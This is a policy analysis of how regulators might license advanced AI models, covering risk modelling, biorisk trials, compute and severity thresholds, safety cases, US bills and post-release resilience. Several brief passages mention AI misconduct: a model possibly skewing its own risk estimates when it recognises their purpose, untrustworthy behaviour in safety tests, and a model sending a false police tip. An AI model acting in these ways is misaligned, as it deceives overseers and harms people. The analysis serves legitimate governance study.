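Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, instead of giving exact probabilities, and they write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The bands are an honest way to present rough guesses, but if each of the three probabilities in the formula could be anywhere within a tenfold band, their product could be anywhere within a thousandfold range.

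The framework covers far more than SaferAI's nine cyberattacks, including indirect harm to society, whereas SaferAI does not claim that its method works for gradual effects such as lost jobs. But Murray and colleagues describe the selection of scenarios that PRA for AI produces as "systematic, but potentially overwhelming". The bands are also too coarse for some purposes. A 2.5-fold increase, as in the ransomware example, would more often than not leave a scenario in the same tenfold band.

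### Estimates of biological risk

Biological attacks are so rare that analysts have too few past cases to calculate a baseline, but they can ask forecasters instead. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

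Most of the experts did not expect a model to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. They thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate fell to 0.4% if screening of synthetic gene orders were mandatory and the best models were kept private and better protected against misuse.

An increase of 1.2 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The survey set a minimum size for the epidemic but no maximum, so the true figure could be many times higher.

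Luca Righetti and John Halstead have made forecasts that start from a possible experimental result. According to Murray and colleagues, they ask how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI enabled an extra 10% of science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. This separates the students' success from the number of people who would want to cause an epidemic, since an experiment can measure only the first.

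Several teams have since measured people's success with and without AI. In a 2025 trial, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, while those who had only the internet scored 25%. Each group had just eight to ten people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a larger effect on problems solvable at a computer, where novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it.

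The results in a real laboratory were much less striking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted practical tasks in the summer of 2025. Only 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those with AI did tend to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight reduction and more than a doubling.

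These trials suggest that AI helps less as the work becomes more physical, although they involved different people, models and tasks. The laboratory trial is the best evidence of the three about novices, and it suggests that the models of mid-2025 were unlikely to give them very large uplift. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can already do the practical work and might need help with something else. It also does not establish how much the considerably better models of late 2026 would help.

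### Locating disagreements and comparing safeguards

The $102 million baseline for ransomware may be badly wrong, but critics can see how it was calculated. If they think there are 30 such groups instead of ten, they can change that number and triple the total. A company's claim that its model offers no "significant" uplift is much harder to dispute, because nobody knows what result would prove it wrong.

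The same calculation can compare safeguards. Halving the chance that malicious code runs would halve the harm, saving about $51 million a year. Halving the average ransom would save only about $11 million, because recovery makes up most of the cost. The number of criminal groups is uncertain, but this hardly affects the comparison because it changes both savings in the same proportion. Participants in the 2026 workshop made a similar point about using several risk models at once. Two models may give very different estimates of the yearly damage and still show that the same safeguard would help most.

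Even a ranking can be wrong if people change their behaviour. If nobody paid ransoms, the calculation would subtract only the $165,000 average payment from the harm of each attack and leave the other 80% in place. But criminals who expected no money would have little reason to attack, so the number of groups would fall. A policy that looks mediocre in the calculation could therefore be the best one available.

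### Missing scenarios and dependent steps

Jackson and colleagues write in the workshop paper that engineers in fields such as nuclear power can clearly specify and bound the ways a system might fail. "Crucially, this condition does not hold for frontier AI systems", they add, because these systems have general abilities and operate in open-ended surroundings. This somewhat overstates what nuclear engineers can do, since they can bound the release but cannot show that their list of accidents is complete. An AI risk model has no comparable physical limit, so a scenario missing from its list could add any amount to the total.

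For this reason, workshop participants thought that many current estimates are lower bounds. Lower bounds are enough to find the most important pathways, but a safety limit needs an upper bound. SaferAI's choice of nine scenarios makes the problem worse in one respect, because the team favoured attacks that had been common in the past. A kind of attack that AI made possible for the first time would have no baseline and would probably not be on the list.

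The estimates are also weak on very large losses. The experts gave ranges for the average damage, not the worst case, and the team fitted these ranges with curves that have a fixed maximum. This matters little for a ransomware attack on one small company, but more for heavy-tailed losses, such as those from an attack that spreads through shared software. SaferAI recommends estimating such losses separately.

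Estimates are also difficult because steps in an attack can depend on one another. If an attack has four steps that each succeed half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time when the steps are independent, but 50% of the time when the same skill determines success at every step. AI is likely to link steps in this way, because a model that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it. SaferAI tries to allow for this by asking how likely each step is to succeed if the one before it did. But it doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people.

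Connecting every pair of quantities would quickly become unmanageable, since five quantities have ten possible pairs and ten have 45. Many workshop participants doubted that such detail was worthwhile when the data were so poor, because each extra connection needs an estimate that may be no better than a guess. Others wanted enough detail to show how a safeguard would work. Participants also disagreed about which kind of diagram or network suits which kind of risk, and two teams that choose differently may produce results that are hard to compare.

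Most of these calculations also describe a single moment. SaferAI modelled how attackers would use AI in some detail but left out new defences, reasoning that attackers would probably adopt AI faster. Adding defenders' responses, or simulating how the two sides react to each other, would require estimating many more quantities. Analysts could instead redo the calculations often. Workshop participants generally thought that estimates should be updated after a new model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption, not just on a fixed schedule. They worried that too few people were available to keep up.

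They also disagreed about who should supply the estimates. Few people know both AI and a field such as virology well. Superforecasters are easier to find, but it is unclear whether they can judge highly technical steps. Experts simulated by an AI model are fast and cheap, which is why SaferAI could cover nine scenarios. Some participants objected that this relies on an AI model to estimate the danger of AI models. A more capable model might also recognise what its answers were for and skew them.

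### Few events to check the estimates against

Analysts cannot check estimates of AI catastrophes against past records, as an insurer can check a flood model against decades of floods, because the events that matter most have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a calculation instead. For example, analysts could use the laboratory trial of 2025 to correct an estimate of how much AI helps novices with practical work, but not to test the chance of an epidemic. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the answer. This shows where better evidence would help most, but not whether the answer is right.

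AI's effect on harm could be hard to measure even for ransomware, which should be one of the easiest cases because criminals attack companies every day. The security company Sophos found that the average ransom payment rose by a factor of 2.6 in one year and halved in the next, and swings of that size could hide a 2.5-fold increase in harm caused by AI. Measuring the effect will also get harder once most criminals use AI, because there will be no current attacks without it to serve as a baseline.

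Even with perfect records, it would take a very long time to tell whether AI has raised the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic. The chance of ten years without one is about 97% if the yearly chance is 0.3%, and still about 86% if AI has raised it to 1.5%.

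## What a licensing decision can rest on instead

A licensing agency would have to decide on a model within months, long before anyone could check an estimate of its harm against events. It could base the decision on something easier to observe, such as the computing power used to train the model, the model's abilities or the developer's precautions. Each of these can replace only part of the reactor calculation.

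### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For most language models, a good approximation is:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 35 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

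Compute takes the place of a reactor's thermal power, from which an engineer can estimate the stock of iodine-131. Evidence of compute is easy to obtain. If a company has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 145 days. A regulator who knew about the chips could therefore anticipate the model before it existed, which is more warning than any test of a finished model gives.

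However, there is no fixed ratio of danger to training operations like the 25,100 curies of iodine per megawatt of reactor power. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ two years later. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with far less compute.

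Most American laws and bills on advanced models set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. The European Union's is 10²⁵, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that EU regulators can also designate smaller models directly. The July version of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run. It directs the official in charge to consider efficiency gains when reviewing the threshold, but allows that official only to raise it. If the same ability keeps taking less computation to train, the threshold would have to be lowered to keep covering it.

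The bill also classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. Only "very large" developers, those that have had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, must have an outside organisation judge whether their precautions are adequate. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model would not have to. Compute and spending are useful for choosing which models to examine, but two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

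### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold depends on what the finished model can do, which makes it the closest substitute for a reactor's radioactive inventory. The evidence comes from tests with the safeguards switched off, and sometimes from trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't.

The developer normally sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, largely keeps this arrangement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies asked instead for binding government standards with mandatory independent evaluations.

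Some results will be hard to interpret, whoever judges them. Suppose an agency forbids the release of any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of success in dangerous laboratory work. The 2025 laboratory trial could not have shown whether a model reached that threshold, because its results were consistent with anything from a slight reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

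A larger trial would help. If 5% of novices succeed unaided, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling is roughly:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. The 2025 trial had 153 participants altogether. Developers release new models every few months, so by the time an agency had recruited 862 novices and watched them work, few people might still be using the model it was studying.

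Tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a threshold also needs a safety margin. Nobody has a good method for deciding how wide that margin should be.

### Hazard categories for nuclear facilities and AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the unsigned plan that borrows from the Energy Department, would replace the companies' separate thresholds with one federal scale. The department's own scale, set out in a 1992 standard, has three categories.

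| Category | Possible consequences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant effects beyond the site | A reactor producing more than 20 megawatts of heat |
| 2 | Significant effects across the site | 900 grams of plutonium-239 |
| 3 | Significant effects only close to the material | 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 |

The standard gives a threshold quantity, T, for each radioactive substance in categories 2 and 3. If a building holds several substances, its operator divides each quantity, q, by its threshold and adds up the results. The building reaches the category if:

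q₁/T₁ + q₂/T₂ + … ≥ 1

The category 3 threshold for caesium-137 is 60 curies. For example, a laboratory with 4.2 grams of plutonium-239 and 30 curies of caesium-137 has half the threshold amount of each, so it belongs in category 3.

The department derived these thresholds from assumed releases and from doses at fixed distances, so they can change when the dose estimates do. The agency that runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories later raised its category 3 threshold for plutonium-239 to 38.6 grams. But anyone with the right equipment can still measure how much plutonium is in the building, and an operator who wants a lower category can remove some of it.

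Under the AI framework, federal agencies for standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health would define the levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and examiners stationed inside the companies would check that safeguards matched the levels. The agencies would have no common unit for adding up these dangers. A model moderately skilled at both biology and working unsupervised might be more dangerous than one highly skilled at only one of them. A developer also cannot remove an ability as reliably as an operator removes plutonium, because further training may restore it.

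The framework also cites the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which are a better match. A biosafety level depends on how infectious a germ is, how it spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. It does not depend on the quantity of germs, because they multiply. Experts assign the level based on long experience of natural infections and laboratory accidents, and each level requires particular equipment and procedures. However, these procedures are for handling a germ inside a laboratory. Even the highest level does not permit anyone to release a germ to the public, whereas an AI developer wants a licence to release a model to the public.

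### Severity thresholds

A severity threshold is the level of death, injury or loss that a law or company policy uses to define a catastrophe. In AI licensing, it takes the place of the dose limit at a reactor's boundary. A reactor applicant can calculate a dose and compare it with the 25 rem limit, but an AI applicant has no equivalent formula for the number of people a model might kill.

Most of the American definitions are close copies of one another.

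| Law or bill | Deaths or serious injuries | Property loss | From a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |
| RAISE Act, after amendment | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft of June 2026 | Similar to the state laws | Similar to the state laws | No |
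| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft omitted the state laws' "single incident" requirement. The same two lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, restored it in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Those two words can decide the outcome. If x₁ to xₙ are the losses from separate incidents, the alternatives are:

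- Total loss: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ is more than $1 billion.
- Single incident: the largest x is more than $1 billion.

The alternatives often agree when losses are very heavy-tailed, because one event makes up much of the total, but they can differ completely when losses are frequent and moderate. SaferAI's baseline puts the damage from a successful ransomware attack at about $0.8 million, so 1,250 attacks would do about $1 billion of damage, yet none would come close to the threshold under the single-incident rule. Thirty poisonings with five victims each would harm 150 people and also fall outside the definition.

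The FRONTIER Act's definitions don't specify what counts as a single incident. NotPetya could count as one because the attackers released one program, even though it damaged companies around the world. It is less clear how to count a flaw that makes AI agents at a thousand companies delete files over several weeks.

Legislators have some reason to keep the requirement. Over enough years, almost any popular product contributes to 50 serious injuries, and cars do so every day. A limit on total harm would need a time period and an estimate of how much of the harm would have happened without AI. Counting the victims of one disaster is much easier. A law could set a yearly limit on the harm a model adds, but the agency would then have to rely on a baseline like the one SaferAI built from rough guesses.

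The definition leaves out other losses too. The FRONTIER Act covers only non-public help with certain weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escapes from human control. An influence campaign would not count. A fall in share prices would not count either, because the bill excludes "the loss of value of equity" from property damage. If AI trading agents repeated the flash crash of 2010, the $1 trillion drop would not in itself count towards the $1 billion threshold. According to CSIS, the EU's approach is broader and includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

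A severity threshold also doesn't specify how likely the catastrophe must be. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act refer to a "foreseeable and material risk", which one official might read as one in a hundred and another as one in a million. This matters more when the threshold is a ground for blocking a model. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reported in October that a draft bill from Anthropic would let the government stop a launch if the model posed a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. The company said it would revise the draft after similar complaints from safety advocates, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after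 a safety backlash* (2026).

### Safety cases

A safety case, which Gary Marcus recommended to the Senate in 2023, can replace more of the reactor calculation than a single threshold can. The developer makes a claim about a particular use, for instance that nobody will be able to cause mass deaths with a model that runs only on the company's own servers. The developer then breaks that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support.

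In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four main arguments that developers of advanced AI can make for safety: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it is trustworthy enough not to try, or credible AI advisers have judged it safe. Inability is the closest to a physical limit, but it becomes harder to claim as models improve. Relying on controls is similar to a reactor applicant relying on the containment. Trustworthiness has no counterpart in a reactor, and the behaviour of Mythos 5 in AISI's tests shows how hard it is to establish.

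A chain of good evidence can still leave a lot of doubt. If a safety case needs four independent claims to be true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the assessor should be only about 81% sure of all four:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

The other 19% is the chance that the argument is flawed, which is much higher than the chance of a disaster. Unlike a reactor applicant, the developer has no physical limit to rely on if the argument fails.

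Whoever judges a safety case must be able to challenge the applicant's reasoning. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An AI licensing agency could likewise assume that a developer's new model is safe because its earlier models had caused no disaster.

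### Required safeguards and reasonable care

Instead of using a release fraction, an agency could prescribe precautions, such as filters for dangerous requests, security for the weights and a way to switch the model off. To estimate how many dangerous requests get through, the agency could hire people to attack the filters.

If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3 ÷ n, by a statistical rule of thumb. After 3,000 failed attempts, the rate is probably below 0.1%. That could still mean up to 1,000 successes in a million hostile attempts, and the estimate applies only if real attackers behave like the testers. If the developer publishes the weights, the agency can learn almost nothing from the result.

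Shutdown requirements have been unpopular. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills it examined.

A duty of care is more flexible, because the developer chooses the precautions and must show they are reasonable. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable steps. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws.

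This test shifts attention from the model's effects to the developer's conduct, but the consequences are hard to avoid. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is necessary if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a filter costs $20 million a year and prevents an accident that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in that year. If the accident would cost $1 billion, the filter saves an average of $1 million a year, and a careful company could do without it. If the accident would cost $100 billion, the filter saves an average of $100 million a year, and the company should buy it. If L is unknown, nobody can say how much care is reasonable.

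Judges can look at what other companies do, but a whole industry may be careless. Hand also dealt with that problem in 1932, when he held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs had them at the time. An AI agency could be just as strict if it understood the technology well enough to know what the industry had neglected.

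Nuclear regulation applies the ALARA principle alongside dose limits, so a mistaken judgement about what is reasonable can't by itself permit a dose above those limits.

### Refusing a developer who cannot show a limit

A stricter rule would deny a license to any developer who cannot show how much harm a model could do. Reactor applicants already bear the burden of proof. In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a process for releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". CSIS reports that the executive order that followed in June made testing voluntary.

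The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes a similar gap in Britain. It lists ten weaknesses, including the lack of proof of safety before release, of powers to halt a model and of defined risk thresholds. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Proof of safety is a less demanding standard than proof of an upper limit, but either would prevent a model's release until its developer had supplied the proof.

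The best argument for refusing a licence when the risks are uncertain is that a developer may otherwise do better by not looking for dangers. The developer also profits from the release and has the best access to the model, the test results and the staff who trained it. A wrongful approval could do more harm than a wrongful refusal because it could cause an irreversible loss, whereas a refusal delays benefits, which can be substantial, by months or years.

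No developer of a general-purpose model could meet a consequence limit, so requiring one would amount to a ban. The ban would apply equally to a modest improvement on last year's model and to a model that could design viruses. Reactors would fail too if applicants had to limit every consequence, including the cost of evacuations and shutdowns.

Refusal would also leave some risks in place. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more models with published weights, which are easy to adopt and hard to control. A British refusal would not remove those models from the internet. The developer of a refused model might also go on using it, and the incidents that AISI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 came from tests and internal use.

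A narrower rule, requiring the developer to show a limit on the harm from a particular release, seems more workable. The developer could create that limit by restricting the release. For example, a hospital group might use an agent that has no internet access and can change only appointment records. The number of records then limits the direct damage, much as distance from a town limits the number of people near a reactor. Such restrictions work well for agents, whose reach depends on their permissions, but badly for dangerous knowledge, since one authorised user could write down the answer and take it home.

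### The federal bills and the EU Code of Practice

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial proposals for regulating advanced models that Congress had by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
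|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Stage | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft | Revised version of the July bill |
| Condition for release | Government approval | Meeting federal safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |

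The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, is the closest of the three to a reactor licence, because a developer could not release a model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But requiring approval does not settle what evidence should justify it, and an agency could still choose any of the tests described above.

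Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Evaluators would test models before developers used them internally and before release, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources used to develop them. It could require meaningful human oversight of research, which might rule out fully automated AI development. These powers would give the regulator more time to study each model, and it could use them without knowing how much harm the model could do. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

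The proposed legislation's emergency powers would take effect almost at once. They are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said that companies should be able to show they had done their homework before their systems went into wide use.

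The July version of the FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the commerce secretary could restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and each renewal would need a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. A model would therefore keep running if its danger were in doubt, whereas reactor law keeps a plant closed when its safety is in doubt.

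For very large developers, the July text adds a second test. A licensed outside organisation would judge, at least every six months, whether the developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. That is a form of consequence analysis, and the answer depends heavily on the worst case. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits. If the worst case is a $1 billion loss, the model passes even if the catastrophe is certain. If the worst case is the death of all 8 billion people, and officials value each life at $10 million, the model passes only if the chance is below:

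$50 billion ÷ (8 billion × $10 million) ≈ 1 in 1.6 million

No existing test could show that a model meets such a limit.

Obernolte, the July bill's lead Republican, has not joined Trahan's revision. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The White House may act sooner, since a body it calls the SI Force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

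The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more explicit rules for accepting risk. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For each major risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It explains which tiers are acceptable and why, and leaves a safety margin for errors in the tests and weaknesses in the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the risk again, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

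The Code does not set a maximum number of deaths or a maximum probability. Developers set the tiers themselves, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. This works around the lack of a formula for total harm, but a company that sets lenient tiers could follow every step and still accept a risk that most people would reject.

### One model under every test

Verdicts on the same model can differ widely. In a hypothetical case, a model's developer has earned $2 billion and spent $4 billion on AI over the past three years. The original training run took 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and reinforcement learning took another 3 × 10²⁵. In a trial, novices with the model were 1.5 times as likely to complete laboratory tasks as novices without it, with a 95% range of 0.8 to 2.8. The model can break into small companies' networks without help, which puts it over the developer's own threshold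 for cyberattacks.

Testers made 3,000 attempts to get past the filters and failed every time. Analysts expect the model to add 1,500 ransomware attacks a year, costing $0.8 million each, and the worst single attack they can construct would cost $200 million. The developer wants to run the model on its own servers.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁶ | 1.14 × 10²⁶ with reinforcement learning, 8.4 × 10²⁵ without | Needs closer examination, but only if reinforcement learning counts |
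| Capability threshold for cyberattacks | Over the line | Release only with safeguards |
| Capability threshold of doubling a novice's success | Could be on either side | Depends on who has the burden of proof |
| $1 billion from a single incident | $200 million | Release |
| $1 billion a year in total | $1.2 billion | Block |
| Safety case | Relies on filters, monitoring and the ability to switch the model off | Release on the developer's servers, but no publication of the weights |
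| Filter failure rate below 0.1% | No failures in 3,000 attempts | Release |
| Reasonable care | Precautions match those of competitors | Probably release |
| Proof of an upper limit on harm | None | Refuse |

The two severity tests give opposite results for the same forecast. Better evidence could settle the biology result, but whether to count one incident or a year of incidents is a choice about which harms the law should prevent.

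The choice of bill would matter as much as the evidence. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would need approval before release if the model counted as advanced. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not require an outside organisation to weigh the model's benefits against its risks, because the developer spends too little. The commerce secretary could still issue an emergency order, but would have to find an imminent risk that one incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The worst attack in the analysts' forecast would cause damage equal to a fifth of the $1 billion threshold.

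## Limiting harm after an AI model is released

Whichever test an agency uses, it will sometimes approve a model that later contributes to serious harm. Nuclear regulators prepare for a similar failure by setting an emergency planning zone around each plant. The people an AI model might hurt could be anywhere, but planners can list the systems through which harm would reach them, such as hospital networks, payment systems, power grids and the companies that make synthetic DNA. The owners of these systems are known, and they can prepare for an attack without knowing where it will come from.

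*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole countries by assessing how vulnerable and resilient they are to advanced AI. It argues that tests before a model's release have limited power to predict risk, because harm also depends on how people deploy the model and what it interacts with. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many policies focus on a model's capabilities and how developers make them available. It called for societies to build their own ability to adapt.

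### Early access and advance warning

Under staged access, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to everyone else later, if at all. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company let providers of critical infrastructure use the model to repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI, reports that the maker of Firefox used Mythos and shipped 423 security fixes that April, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

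This is good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws, although a count of fixes doesn't measure how many attacks the fixes prevented. Firefox is also an easy case, because its maker employs security engineers and can update most copies automatically. A hospital that depends on an old scanner may have to replace the scanner or wait for the manufacturer to issue a fix.

The time available is short. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Suppose attackers get a comparable model three months after the defenders, and half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive a fix each month. The share still vulnerable when the attackers catch up is:

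(1/2)^3 = 12.5%

That leaves 125,000 of a million computers unrepaired. If owners took three months to repair the first half, 500,000 would remain unrepaired. An agency could therefore tie each stage of a release to the share of systems that owners have repaired rather than to a date, at least when someone can count the systems running the software.

A developer can also warn defenders without giving them the model. Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, told senators about a demonstration in which Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The demonstration gave the owners of those systems a reason to act before an enemy broke in.

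Software companies have used advance warnings for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, normally gives a program's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In 2021 makers took an average of 52 days, down from about 80 days in 2018. But users also have to install the fix. Microsoft released a fix for one flaw about two months before a worm called WannaCry exploited it in May 2017, and WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers. Another worm, NotPetya, exploited the same flaw six weeks later.

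### Incident reports and plans for each sector

Other people can learn from a failed precaution only if somebody reports the failure. California's SB 53 gives developers of advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident.

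CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others confidentially report mistakes and near misses. Trout and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and anonymous, voluntary reporting of the rest. They point to the Closed Claims Project, which collected American malpractice claims and used them to improve medical practice, contributing to a sharp fall in deaths. But doctors repeat similar procedures millions of times, so lessons from one death can help prevent others. An AI catastrophe might have no close precedent, in which case reports of near misses would be the most useful.

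Reports can also arrive too late. Trout and colleagues note that insurance claims often take a year or more to influence how insurers assess risk, and AI changes so fast that many of the lessons would be out of date by then. Lawyers can add to the delay. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

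A response plan sets out who does what once an incident begins. It makes most sense to write one for each sector, since a bank has to stop fraudulent payments while a hospital has to keep treating patients without its computers. American banks already share warnings through a body called FS-ISAC, and Trout and colleagues want the federal government to help set up an equivalent for AI. Writing a plan may take a few months, but training people to carry it out takes longer and has to continue.

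The WannaCry cyberattack illustrates why training matters. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England and led to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally. Nobody was sure who should lead the response, and staff used WhatsApp on their own phones because email was down. This supports the same conclusion as the NRC's simulations of planned and improvised evacuations, but it is weaker evidence because nobody can rerun WannaCry with a well-rehearsed plan.

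### The case for resilience and the problem of speed

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, write that resilience is the most neglected defence and "must become central" to AI policy. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, so they think a defence that depends on keeping those models away from dangerous people will eventually fail. They favour a broad set of defences that includes making the models themselves behave well.

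In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on models rely on a single point of control, which one cheaper way of training could remove. Resilience spreads defences across society and also helps against attacks that involve no AI. Their main example is software security. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they could run the tools on their own systems first, with better access. For biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in both.

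They admit that fifteen-year-olds brought down major shopping sites before the early internet's defences improved, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and spend money, which the US government does badly. Restricting a few companies is tempting partly because it is easier. They answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't help an agency decide about a model before governments improve.

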